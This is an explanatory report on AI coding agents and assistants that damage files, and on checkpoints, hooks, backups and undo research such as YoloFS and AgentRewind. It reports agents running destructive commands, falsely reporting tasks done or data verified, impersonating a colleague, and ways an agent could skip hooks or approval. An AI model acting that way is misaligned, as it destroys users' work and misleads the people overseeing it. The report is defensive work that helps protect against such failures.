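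Lautier's *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve* reports a similar accident a few weeks later that had a much better outcome. An American mortgage seller let Claude Code work overnight with all permission prompts switched off, and on 6 October 2026 the agent put together a faulty command that emptied his main drive. The mistake was at least as sweeping as the one in September, but he recovered 98 percent of his files because a separate storage device on his network copied the whole computer every evening. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic replied that the mode in which a second model reviews each action would almost certainly have blocked the command. This is the developer's own judgement rather than a test result, whereas the recovery shows the value of the backup.

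### What incident reports cannot show

These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many agent runs they come from. The study's 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot therefore don't show which tool is safer. If Claude Code had run a million tasks in the period and Copilot 100,000, Claude Code would have about 10 reports per 100,000 tasks and Copilot 28. The counts also depend on where each tool's users tend to complain and where the researchers looked.

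Severity also affects which incidents people report. Someone who loses a home directory is likely to write about it, but someone who restores a file with one command has little reason to. A second invented example shows how large this effect could be. Agents damage files 1,050 times, and the damage is permanent in 50 cases. People report 40 percent of the permanent cases and 3 percent of the others, which produces 20 reports of permanent damage and 30 of recoverable damage. Permanent damage then makes up 40 percent of the reports, the same share as in the study, but less than 5 percent of all the incidents. Real reporting rates are unknown, so the study's figure is compatible with a wide range of true shares.

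The same selection affects the finding that 68 percent of agents carried on as if nothing had happened. An agent that notices its mistake and restores the file within a minute usually leaves the user with nothing to report, so this kind of evidence almost never shows safeguards working. Errors that nobody notices are missing too, which biases the figures in the opposite direction. The finding that 83 percent of users noticed the harm at once is weak evidence of how visible such errors generally are, because people can report only what they have discovered. Security researchers uncovered most of the cases that the affected user never noticed.

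A report can also be wrong about which program caused the damage. In March 2026, a user claimed that Claude Code was resetting his project every ten minutes and silently destroying his uncommitted work. Bob (2026) repeated the claim in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* and called the evidence thorough. It included more than 95 entries in Git's log at exact ten-minute intervals, a live demonstration and an analysis that seemed to rule out other programs. The user later found that the resets came from a tool he had written himself and left running for a test. A commenter on the forum Hacker News passed on his correction.

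## How the safeguards are added to existing agent tools

Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Visual Studio Code (VS Code, Microsoft's code editor) can all save a project's files automatically while an agent works. These saved states, called checkpoints, let the user undo a bad change with a click or a short command. The makers document the gaps in this protection fairly openly. The largest gap concerns shell commands, which caused many of the reported losses. Users can fill most of the gaps themselves with Git, a few short scripts and a second computer.

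### Checkpoints in four coding tools

The table compares the four tools on the basis of documentation from Anthropic and Cursor, Google's *Checkpointing* and Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*.

| Tool | When it saves | What a restore brings back | Where it keeps the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At every prompt | Files edited with the built-in tools, the conversation, or both | With the session, by default for about 30 days |
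| Cursor | Before "significant changes" | Files modified in the session | On the user's computer, apart from Git |
| Gemini CLI | Before each approved file edit, if the user has switched checkpoints on | All project files and the conversation | In a second Git repository in the home folder |
| VS Code | Before each request | Affected project files and the conversation up to that point | Not stated in the guide |

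In Claude Code, the user picks an earlier prompt from a menu and chooses what to restore. If the user restores only the files, the conversation still describes the undone edits, so the agent may continue as if they were still there. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. Rewinding to an older checkpoint can fail if its snapshots have been deleted, and Claude Code then reports that it restored no files.

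Gemini CLI saves more at each checkpoint. Before making a file edit that the user has approved, it commits the complete state of the project to a shadow repository, separate from the project's own Git history. It also saves the conversation and the pending edit. After a restore, it proposes the same edit again, and the user can run it, change it or ignore it. A separate command, which Google's *Manage sessions and history* compares to Ctrl+Z, lets the user go back to an earlier point in the chat and choose what to revert. Gemini CLI stopped serving consumer accounts on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, but it still works with paid keys.

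In some sessions, VS Code also lets the user keep or undo individual edits without rewinding the conversation. These edits are already on disk while they await review, so any program that runs in the meantime uses them.

Cursor's phrase "significant changes" is vague, but according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3*, Cursor makes a checkpoint on every prompt in which the agent changes code. According to another forum reply, in *Checkpoint storage question*, checkpoints survive a restart of the program but disappear if the user deletes the chat, so they can no longer be used to undo the work done in it.

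### What the checkpoints leave out

What triggers a save is separate from what the save contains. Suppose the web shop's agent changes `pricing.py` with its editing tool and then runs a script that rewrites a list of orders, `orders.csv`. A rewind in Claude Code restores `pricing.py` but not `orders.csv`, because Claude Code doesn't track changes made by shell commands. This leaves the project in a state that never existed before. Gemini CLI should restore both files, since it saved the whole project before the edit. But if the agent had run the script first, there might have been no checkpoint to return to, because Google's documentation mentions only file-editing tools as triggers. Restoring the whole project also removes any changes the user has made by hand since the checkpoint.

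Microsoft warns that restoring a checkpoint in VS Code doesn't reverse terminal commands, network requests or deployments, and refers users to Git and the outside service's recovery features. Cursor's documentation doesn't discuss shell commands, but a user reported in the forum thread *Lost dozens of files* that the agent had moved an app's code to another folder from the command line, which broke the app. When the user restored a checkpoint, Cursor deleted the moved files without putting them back in their original place. This is a single report, and the cause may have been a bug, but it shows that a restore can itself delete files, so it is sensible to commit the current state to Git first.

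Some gaps in these safeguards depend on how the agent runs. Claude Code can pass part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context, and rewinding usually doesn't undo the subagent's edits. In Cursor, agents that run in the background or in the cloud have no restore button. This is intentional, according to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*.

Other gaps depend on the files. Claude Code doesn't restore files that are links to a copy stored elsewhere, which some package installers create in large numbers, but it reports how many files it skipped. Docker's *Snapshots* describes a similar feature for Docker's agent program. The feature leaves out new files larger than 2 MiB and everything outside the agent's working directory. It also follows the project's Git ignore rules, so files the developer excluded from Git aren't saved either. Tabnine, whose coding agent uses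 Git for its checkpoints, warns that if Git isn't installed, the agent silently saves no checkpoints. Users could easily miss this until they need to restore one.

A service that hosts the whole project can include more in its checkpoints than a tool on a user's own computer, which has no comparable control over a database that runs somewhere else. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, its checkpoints include connected databases as well as files and the conversation, which is why Jason Lemkin could recover his deleted data. Anthropic and Cursor advise people to keep using Git for permanent history.

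The checkpoint pages for the four tools describe how the features should behave, but they don't report how often people need a restore or how often one succeeds. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* comes closest. It explains that Hermes Agent no longer makes checkpoints by default because "most users never use /rollback" and the stored copies take up a lot of space over time. It gives no figure, and low use could mean that the agent rarely makes serious mistakes, that users rely on Git instead, or that they don't notice the mistakes. A rarely needed feature could still be worth the disk space if it saves someone's work.

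### Commits after every turn in OpenClaw

Personal assistants need a slightly different arrangement, because their most valuable files are often notes and instructions rather than code. OpenClaw keeps these in a folder called the workspace. Its *Agent workspace* recommends backing up the folder in a private Git repository, and OpenClaw creates a local repository in every new workspace if Git is installed. The timing of commits depends on the user's instructions rather than a fixed schedule, so the repository may go weeks without a new commit.

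A plugin can automate the commits. ClawHub's *ClawVC* describes one that runs two Git commands after each turn, which is the agent's work in response to a message. The first, `git add -A`, selects every new, changed or deleted file that the ignore rules don't exclude, and the second commits them. The user can then list recent changes, view the differences or undo a change by its number. Git compares the contents of the folder regardless of which tool changed them, so these commits also capture changes that shell commands made in the workspace. Missing those changes is the biggest weakness of Claude Code's checkpoints.

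The method is still fairly coarse. If the agent creates a file and deletes it in the same turn, the history never contains it. Background jobs and manual edits don't trigger a commit, so their changes go into the commit for the next turn. If the owner corrects a note at noon and the agent adds a wrong line to it at one o'clock, a single commit holds both changes, and undoing that commit also removes the correction.

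ClawVC covers only the workspace. OpenClaw stores its main settings, login details, conversation database and centrally managed skills in other folders, and advises against committing them to the workspace repository. The agent can also work outside the workspace. OpenClaw warned in an earlier version of its guide that the workspace is only the default folder and that tools can reach the rest of the computer unless the user turns on sandboxing.

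The plugin also has a plan mode, a simple gate that changes OpenClaw's settings so that the agent can read and search but can't write files or run commands. ClawHub lists the switch for this mode among the plugin's tools but doesn't specify whether the agent can operate it. If it can, plan mode relies on the agent's cooperation. ClawHub hasn't published any tests of how reliably the commits or the undo function work.

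### Running tests through hooks

Tests protect the user only if they run at the right moment, and the model may not follow an instruction such as "always run the tests". A hook is more dependable because the harness runs it. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* defines hooks as commands, web requests, model prompts or subagents that Claude Code starts automatically at fixed points in its work. Typical uses in Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* are formatting code after each edit and blocking dangerous commands.

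A hook can stop a tool call only if it runs before the call, so one that runs tests afterwards can only report a failure. An example from Anthropic attaches a command to the two tools for writing and editing files. Tests attached this way wouldn't run after a shell command changed the same files, so running them again when the agent finishes its turn is safer.

A hook can also fail to block an action because it returns the wrong number. Every program returns a number when it ends, by convention 0 for success and 1 for failure. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that Claude Code blocks an action only if the hook returns 2. Test programs usually return 1 when a test fails, so if a developer connects one directly to a hook, the hook will not block the action. The hook needs an extra line that turns a 1 into a 2. The easiest way to find this mistake is to break something on purpose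 and check whether the hook blocks the action.

Git has its own version of this mechanism, the pre-commit hook, a script that runs before Git stores a commit. With this hook, any exit code other than 0 stops the commit, so an ordinary test program works without changes. But anyone who can run Git, including an agent with a shell, can skip the hook by adding `--no-verify` to the commit command. Teams therefore repeat the tests in continuous integration, on a machine the agent doesn't control.

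Pre-commit checks suit software projects, where a faulty edit does little harm until someone merges it. They are less suitable for an assistant that works directly with its live files. If the assistant empties the owner's task list, blocking the commit doesn't restore the tasks, and it leaves the change out of the history. For such an assistant, it is better to commit every state first and test it afterwards.

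VS Code offers a gate that acts earlier, before an edit is saved. The user can list file name patterns that match, for example, settings files or files that hold passwords, and VS Code then shows any proposed edit to a matching file and asks for approval. VS Code also has a feature called Rubber Duck, in which a second model reviews the agent's plans, code and tests. Rubber Duck is advisory because it can't change or block anything, and the harness decides what to do with its criticism.

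### Retrofitting a personal assistant

The following invented example shows how the parts fit together, but not how many errors they would catch in practice. An assistant runs on its owner's home computer and keeps its settings, skills, memory and task list in one folder. It can run shell commands and send email. A background job copies appointments from the owner's calendar into the task list every ten minutes.

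The owner starts with an inventory of everything the assistant can change or needs in order to work.

| Item | What changes it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| `tasks.json` (42 open tasks) | Assistant, calendar job, owner | Git and tests |
| `memory/` and `skills/` | Assistant | Git and tests |
| `settings.json` | Owner, sometimes the assistant | Git and approval |
| `conversations.sqlite` | Harness, all the time | Database backup |
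| `.env` (passwords) | Owner | Encrypted backup, outside Git |
| Sent email | Assistant | Approval |

The inventory takes only time, and it is most useful for finding items that Git can't protect. It goes out of date when the assistant installs another program or starts storing something in a new place, so the owner has to repeat it occasionally.

Next, the owner keeps secrets out of the history. OpenClaw's suggested ignore list excludes `.env` files, key files and anything whose name begins with "secrets". These rules match file names, not contents, so if the assistant writes a password into a memory note, Git will store it, and deleting the line later won't remove it from earlier commits. Selvanathan takes the opposite approach in *How I back up an OpenClaw assistant without leaking private state*, copying only selected text files into the backup and leaving out screenshots, PDFs and private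 imports. This is safer for privacy, but a file the owner forgets to select has no history.

Ignored files also need their own backup, or a restored assistant may not be able to log in anywhere. According to OpenClaw's *Backups*, scheduled Git backups sent to a remote server leave out login details by default, so after a restore the owner has to pair devices and log in to the model providers again. Backups that stay on the owner's computer are complete by default.

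The third step is to keep a copy that the assistant can't write to. Pushing commits to GitHub isn't quite enough, because the assistant has its owner's access rights and can probably overwrite or delete them there. It is safer to have a second machine fetch the commits, using a password that the assistant's computer doesn't have. The owner should set this machine to refuse any history from which earlier commits have disappeared, because otherwise it will copy the damage. OpenClaw describes a similar way to fetch databases with `sqlite3_rsync`, a tool that transfers only the changed parts.

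An old laptop can serve as the second machine. The main weakness is the interval between copies. If the second machine fetches once a night, an accident in the evening can destroy a whole day's work. For databases, OpenClaw also describes Litestream, a program that continuously sends changes to online storage and reduces the possible loss to seconds. Litestream doesn't copy settings or workspace files.

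The fourth step is to commit after every turn. ClawVC can do this for an assistant based on OpenClaw, and a two-line script is enough for others. Text files take up little space, although a long series of small commits can be tedious to search.

The database doesn't belong in these commits, because a program that copies a database file while another program is writing to it may end up with a mix of the old and new versions. For this reason, OpenClaw warns users never to copy its live database files and provides a backup command that produces a consistent snapshot. Its Git backups turn each table into text in a fixed order so that Git can compare versions. They create a commit only if something has changed.

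The calendar job causes a related problem because it writes to the same task list as the assistant. The owner can solve this with a lock, a marker that one program sets while it is working so that the other waits. The assistant's harness holds the lock from the start of a turn until the commit and the tests are finished. It hardly matters if this makes an appointment appear a minute late. However, a lock works only if every program checks for it before writing, and the owner's text editor won't do that.

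The fifth step is to write a few small tests. This one fails if a list that used to contain tasks is now empty:

```python
import json, subprocess

def tasks(version):
    text = subprocess.check_output(["git", "show", f"{version}:tasks.json"])
    return json.loads(text or "[]")

if tasks("accepted") and not tasks("HEAD"):
    raise SystemExit("The task list is empty")
```

`HEAD` is Git's name for the newest commit, and `accepted` is a label that the test script moves forward whenever all tests pass. The test reads both versions from the history, not the live folder, so the version it checks is the one that receives the label. If the test fails, the script restores the files from the accepted version, commits the result and sends the owner a message. The faulty version stays in the history, where the owner can examine it.

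Other tests could check that the settings file is readable, that every skill has a description, and that the memory index doesn't refer to missing notes. None of them can check whether a note is true. Tests can also raise false alarms. For example, if the assistant removes completed tasks, a test that the task list isn't empty will fail when the owner finishes the last one. The owner can avoid this by having the assistant mark tasks as done instead of removing them.

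Test speed matters more here than in ordinary software because the tests run so often. With 20 turns an hour, a three-second test uses one minute of every hour, and a two-minute test uses forty. A slow test, such as one that starts a fresh copy of the assistant and gives it a sample task, is better run once a night. But any of the day's turns could then have caused a failure, so the owner must either find the bad change or give up good changes along with it. If tests have a time limit, the script must treat an unfinished test as a failure, since it hasn't shown that the change is safe.

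The sixth step is to sort the assistant's actions into three groups. It may read files, search the calendar and draft text freely. It may change tasks, notes and skills as long as the tests pass afterwards. It needs approval to send email, spend money, install software, delete anything outside its folder, or change the settings. It also needs approval to change the tests, because otherwise it could rewrite them so that they pass.

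The grouping causes the owner some interruptions, and it works only if it is enforced. If the assistant can read the file that contains the email password, it can send a message from a script without triggering the approval prompt. The password has to be in a separate program, under another user account, that shows the owner each message and sends it only after a click. "Free" actions can also cause harm, because the address an assistant requests when it opens a web page can contain private data.

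The last step is to rehearse a restore before anyone needs it. The owner restores the backup into an empty folder, starts a second copy of the assistant from it, and checks that the tasks are there, a skill runs and the database opens. The owner must switch off email during the rehearsal, or the restored copy might resend the original's messages. OpenClaw's *Backup* supports this process. The program checks an archive before extracting anything, restores only into an empty folder, and leaves it to the owner to put the restored files into use.

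A rehearsal takes perhaps an hour and often reveals something missing, such as a password the owner excluded in the second step and never backed up elsewhere. It can also reveal parts that don't match. According to OpenClaw, its archive doesn't capture the settings and all the databases at the same instant. In the invented assistant, a database saved at 3:00 and a task list saved at 3:01 could disagree about a task the assistant added in between. The owner can usually fix a single mismatch by hand.

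### One faulty edit

At 9:00 on a Tuesday, the newest accepted commit contains all 42 tasks. The owner asks the assistant to sort them by due date, and it runs this command:

```sh
jq 'sort_by(.due)' tasks.json > tasks.json
```

The shell empties the file to prepare for the output before `jq`, a program for processing structured data, has read it, so nothing is left to sort. The command looks reasonable and produces no error message, and the assistant reports that the list is sorted. A checkpoint that covers only the built-in editing tools wouldn't have saved the old list, and a hook attached to those tools wouldn't have run.

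At the end of the turn, the script commits the empty file and runs the tests. The task test fails, so the script restores the accepted version and notifies the owner. The list has been empty for less than a minute. The calendar job, which was waiting for the lock, then adds a dentist's appointment as task 43. The script should also add a message about the failure to the assistant's context. Otherwise the assistant will continue to act as if it had sorted the tasks, and it may run the same command again if the owner complains.

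The restore covers the whole folder, not just the task list, because the assistant may have written a note in the same turn saying that the tasks are now sorted. If the turn also included useful work, such as a new skill, the owner has to recover it from the faulty commit.

Without the lock, the calendar job can run just after the command, find an empty file and write a list that contains only the dentist's appointment. The list is no longer empty, so the test passes and the script labels the new version as accepted. The error stays until the owner notices that 42 tasks are missing. A stricter test, which checks that every task in the accepted version is still in the new one, would have caught the error. But it would also stop the assistant whenever the owner wanted to delete a task, and the owner would have to approve the deletion.

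Suppose the owner notices on Thursday that the tasks are missing. They are still in Tuesday's 9:00 commit, but restoring that version would remove everything added since, so he has to combine the two lists, which may take ten minutes. On Wednesday, however, the assistant prepared its weekly email to a colleague and reported that no work was outstanding. If the email needed approval, the owner had a chance to catch the error. Otherwise, the colleague may already have planned the week around the email.

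## Experiments on undo and staged changes

The makers of coding tools publish little about how often their checkpoints help, but researchers have measured undo in controlled experiments. Two of the systems they built, YoloFS and AgentRewind, let the agent return to an earlier state when it notices a mistake. Both improved results considerably, but in both the agent received a clear sign that something was wrong, either a list of changed files or a message from an outside checker. A study of 95 failed runs suggests that agents often ignore such signs, and that restoring an earlier state doesn't help with many of their mistakes.

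### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS in response to the damage reports they had collected, in which neither users nor agents could reliably tell what a command had done to the disk. A file system is the part of the operating system that reads, writes, renames and deletes files when programs request it. YoloFS is a layer above the ordinary Linux file system, and the agent's commands can access the disk only through this layer. It therefore catches every change the commands make to files, including changes made by any script or installer they start.

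When a command changes a file, YoloFS first copies the file into a separate store and applies the change to the copy. The agent then sees the changed version, while the real file stays as it was. A deleted file disappears only from the agent's view. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and can apply them to the real files (commit), discard them, or leave them staged for later. The agent can't take any of these actions, so it can't approve its own work.

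YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, because having only one review at the end would make it hard to undo a single bad command. It keeps a journal of every change and of what was there before, and a snapshot is a marker in this journal. The entries between two markers show what one command did, and the agent receives them as a short list of created, changed and deleted files. If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier marker. YoloFS keeps the abandoned entries, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake, and the user can still see what happened.

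Suppose the web shop's agent runs a clean-up script that removes old logs but also deletes `pricing.py`. The deletion is only staged, so the real file stays on disk. The agent sees the deletion in the list, goes back to the marker before the script, and removes the logs some other way.

Undoing changes can't protect a password that an agent has already read, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing certain accesses, by default any in the home directory. The prompt shows the file and the operation instead of a long command, and the user can turn the answer into a rule for that location. YoloFS controls only files, so an email sent during a staged session goes out immediately and the output commit problem remains.

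### The case against Git, snapshots and overlays

Zhong and colleagues built a new tool for storing old versions of files, although others already exist. They argue that Git misses ignored files and anything outside the project, and that the agent can delete Git's history, as happened in several reported incidents. Extending Git to everything the agent can access would be slow, because Git finds changes by scanning the folders it tracks.

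File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take snapshots of whole folders or disks, but they don't separate the agent's changes from anyone else's. If the owner writes a letter while the agent is working in the same folder, rolling the folder back removes the letter too. These file systems also store data in their own formats, so most people would have to move their files to one of them before they could use its snapshots.

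An overlay comes closest to YoloFS. It leaves the original files untouched and collects all changes in a second layer on top. But one layer shows only the combined result of all the commands. To undo them individually, the system has to add a layer for each snapshot and search the whole stack whenever it looks for a file. In the researchers' tests, the standard Linux overlay failed at about 50 snapshots, while YoloFS didn't slow down as snapshots accumulated. When they built and repeatedly changed the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. The overlay took 18 percent longer than YoloFS.

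These are good reasons to build YoloFS, but not to give up Git. Someone whose agent works in a single folder can avoid several of the problems by keeping the repository outside that folder and committing after every step, as AgentRewind does.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents would use the ability to undo changes, Zhong and colleagues wrote eleven tasks in which an ordinary request causes hidden damage. In one, a command that should check the code for style errors also deletes source files. In another, an installation script overwrites the project's settings. Some of the harmful instructions were in a single readable script, while others were reached through a chain of scripts or were inside a compiled program whose source code the agent didn't have. The researchers ran the tasks in Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and in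 three other harnesses. They added no instruction to look for damage.

| Set-up | Agent undid the damage | Agent accepted the damage, which stayed staged | Agent asked the user first | Real files damaged | Command failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

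Codex prompted the user for approval because its sandbox had blocked the commands, not because it had detected a problem. Each prompt showed the command but not its hidden effects, so a user might well have approved it. Zhong and colleagues therefore don't count these prompts as successes.

With YoloFS, the agent often reacted as a careful programmer would. After the style check, it noticed that two files were missing, reasoned that this "seems unusual for a linting tool", and rolled back the change. When a packaging command deleted the source folder, the agent rolled back first and then traced the cause through three levels of scripts.

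In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. In one, a deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal deployment. In the other two, it accepted overwritten settings as the expected result of an installation and of a repair command. A list of changed files is enough to expose a style checker that deletes code, but it is much less useful when the damage looks like part of the job, because the agent then needs to know what the owner wanted.

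The user could still have rejected these three changes, but nobody tested whether real people would, because a program played the user. A person would have seen which files had changed, which is better information than Codex's prompt provides, but could have made the same mistake as the agent.

The test also had only eleven tasks. If they were a random sample of harmful commands, the true rate of self-correction could be anywhere from roughly 40 to 90 percent. The researchers designed every command to do harm, so the test can't show how often an agent would wrongly undo a legitimate clean-up. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers kept them small to make the danger easier for the agents to discover, but this also kept the list of changes short. An agent could more easily miss two deleted files in a build that writes thousands of files.

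The experiment also changed two things at once. YoloFS let the agent see the effects of each command and reverse them, and the agent could do neither without it. Testing a version that listed the effects but had no undo would show how much of the benefit came from noticing them. The list alone might have been enough where Git still held the old files.

### Interruptions on routine tasks

People tend to switch off a safeguard that gets in their way. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying, deleting or searching for a file. The automatic user agreed to every request and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could.

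| Set-up | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

The success rates of 99 and 98 percent differ by about one task, so YoloFS had no measurable effect on success. It reduced interruptions mainly inside the project, where it never prompted the user and Claude Code alone did so 0.8 times per task. For files outside the project, YoloFS prompted 0.9 times per task and Claude Code 1.1 times. Codex prompted as rarely as YoloFS without staging anything, because its sandbox lets commands write freely inside the project. Staging therefore isn't necessary to keep prompts rare, but it makes unapproved changes reversible.

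The count leaves out the review at the end of a session. If every task ended with one review, the figure for YoloFS would rise from 0.4 to 1.4, above Claude Code's 0.9. That comparison would be unfair for longer work, where one review might cover a hundred operations, but such a review would also take longer. The researchers did not measure how much time or care people would spend on it. They also told all the agents to use shell commands. Claude Code asks for permission to run most of these but not to read project files with its own tools, so it may interrupt people less in ordinary use.

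### AgentRewind and the value of a note

YoloFS restores files but not the conversation, while *AgentRewind* restores both and gives the agent two extra tools to do it. One lists earlier points in the run and what happened after each. The other returns to a chosen point and requires the agent to write a note about what it tried and learned. The harness then resets the working folder, removes the later part of the conversation and inserts the note. It takes the earlier steps from a log instead of running them again, so a message sent before the chosen point isn't sent twice.

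The designers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that fails. A run ends when everything passes or when the same requirement fails five times in a row. The table gives the share of assignments that two models completed under four strategies, averaged over three runs.

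| Strategy after a failed check | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Carry on, while a second model can block any action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again from scratch with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Restarting from scratch is a crude form of undo. With GPT-5.4, restarting improved on continuing by 15.8 percentage points, and AgentRewind added another 9.8 by letting the agent keep the good part of its work. With the smaller model, AgentRewind completed more assignments than restarting, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The blocking model nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, apparently because it stopped many actions the agent needed.

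One task shows the advantage of returning to the right point. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and produce a catalogue of test files, six of which were deliberately faulty and had to stay unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which replaced the six files with valid ones. When the agent continued from there, it made new faulty files, but they didn't match the originals. When it started again, it recovered the originals each time but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 further attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs and used the correct setting.

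The designers also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time. When they restored the conversation but not the files, success fell to 43.9 percent, well below the 62.2 percent for carrying on without any undo, presumably because the agent continued as if the files were also in their earlier state. Restoring the files but not the conversation gave 65.9 percent, hardly better than carrying on. Claude Code's rewind menu offers to restore either one alone, so these results matter to its users. Restoring both without the note gave only 51.2 percent, since the agent no longer knew what had gone wrong and could easily do it again.

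The clearest evidence for undo comes from 50 runs that had failed while continuing forwards. Researchers made two identical copies of each run's final state, then let one agent only continue forwards and let the other also go back. The agent that could go back rescued 15 runs, and the other rescued 4.

These results depend on an outside checker that reliably reports and describes failures. Few people have such a checker for their daily work, and without one the agent would have to notice by itself that it was stuck. The assignments also suit undo particularly well. The designers included an assignment only if a solution that did the steps in the wrong order failed, and many assignments involve operations that destroy data. The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, where AgentRewind completed about 74 tasks, compared with 70 for carrying on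 and 63 for starting again. Every assignment in the designers' own set can also be solved without undo, so a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes could benefit less.

### Undo beyond the working folder

The effect of undo is harder to isolate in STRATUS, a team of agents that maintains cloud services. Zhong and colleagues list it among the systems that treat an agent's actions as transactions. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, compares STRATUS with Claude Code and Codex as complete agents. These differ in much more than their ability to undo, so a difference in score can't show what undo contributed. A direct test would compare STRATUS with and without the ability to reverse actions, much as AgentRewind's designers did with their 50 failed runs.

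Restoring saved files can also be the wrong choice when later work depends on them. *DART* (2026), which presents a recovery method for agents that follow a structured workflow, concludes that saved state is necessary but not sufficient. For example, if an agent places an order based on a budget it calculated, and the harness then restores the state from before the calculation, the order no longer has a basis. The method therefore checks whether a restore is compatible with later work that must stay in place. In the paper's tests, it corrected cases in which simpler local recovery failed, and it repeated less work than rerunning the whole task.

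An agent's own undo log has little value if the agent can't find out what happened elsewhere. *UndoBench* tested a recovery method that recorded every call in a local journal but could neither query the outside service nor run prepared steps to reverse its actions. Among trials whose matching run without a fault succeeded, this method recovered in 43.9 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for simply retrying. The experiment withheld those abilities deliberately, so it isn't a fair test of journals in general.

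In the same benchmark, idempotency keys reduced duplicates so little overall because only three of the twelve services honoured them. On those three, the agents that could do the task always recovered without duplicates. In five workflows with no protection on the service's side, all 400 trials produced a duplicate. These main results come from two small open models, but commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

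### What restoring would have done in 95 failed runs

The experiments show that agents can benefit from undo under the right conditions. Wang and colleagues instead examined 95 published runs that had failed. Of these, 88 came from agent teams answering questions that required research or the use of files, and the other seven came from a mixed collection that includes programming tasks. For each run, they asked where the fatal error occurred and whether restoring the agent's own state to just before that point would have been enough to save the run.

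The researchers found that a restore would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and a restore would have brought back the same fault. In ten of these, the agent managing a team had passed on a garbled or substituted version of the task, so restoring the team members would have given them the same wrong task again. In the other four of the 95 runs, the error had spread to shared state that a local restore doesn't reach.

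Detection was often a bigger problem than repair. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. One agent, asked to verify the distances to some gyms, noted that they were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses removed the error completely. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief.

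The researchers also recorded which safeguards would have detected the error and been able to reach it. Several safeguards could apply to the same run.

| Safeguard | Runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 |
| A fixed agreement on the task and its limits | 64 |
| Human review | 31 |
| Tests | 20 |
| Checkpoints | 1 |

The last row seems to contradict the finding that a restore would have been enough in 35 runs. The likely reason is that a checkpoint can repair an error but can't detect one, and this table counts only safeguards that would also have detected the error. The figure for tests is probably low because of the tasks, since it is easier to write a test for a program than for the answer to a research question.

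All these figures are judgements by a language model. One copy of Claude read each run and filled in a form according to written rules, and no human annotated the runs a second time to measure agreement. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. Earlier human annotations give the figures some support. People had already marked the decisive mistake in the 88 question-answering runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mark in 52 of them. Claude placed the start before the human mark in 37 runs, which is compatible with the human annotation because an error can enter before the decisive step.

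The judgements are also counterfactual, and nobody reran the agents with a checkpoint or a judge to see whether the result improved. An independent judge that could have noticed an error might still have overlooked it, as the agents did, or raised false alarms in runs that were going well. Like the incident reports, the sample leaves out runs in which an agent caught its error and succeeded.

The runs provide almost no evidence about damage to outside systems. No agent changed a shared system in any run, and in 92 runs no action touched one. Wang and colleagues illustrate this kind of harm with a run from another collection, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state could have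 ended the wait, but it would have left the false name on the account.

The high share of faulty plans is less of a problem for AgentRewind than for the plain restore that Wang and colleagues considered, which erases the agent's experience along with its mistake. AgentRewind passes that experience back in a note, so an agent that returns to a point before it made the plan can choose a different one. This may be why the note made so much difference in the experiment. The note wouldn't help if the task description itself was wrong, unless somebody corrected the description.

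### When undo leaves fewer errors

Because undo depends on detection, two shares determine how many errors it removes. Let *d* be the share of wrong changes that are noticed in time, and *r* the share of those that going back and trying again puts right. Then:

*errors kept = errors made × (1 − d × r)*

In the YoloFS test, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks. At that rate, 27 of 100 wrong changes would remain. In the 95 failed runs, something flagged a problem in 31 percent, and a restore would have been enough in 37 percent. If these shares applied independently, 89 of 100 wrong changes would remain. Neither figure is a forecast, because the damage in the YoloFS test was unusually easy to notice and a collection of failed runs contains few successful recoveries.

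If nobody notices the errors in time, *d* is zero, and undo can only make them easier to repair later. A user who discovers after a week that a source folder was deleted can restore it from a version history in a minute, but without one might need days to rewrite it. YoloFS protects the original files only until the user commits the staged changes, so after that the user needs Git or a backup to recover them.

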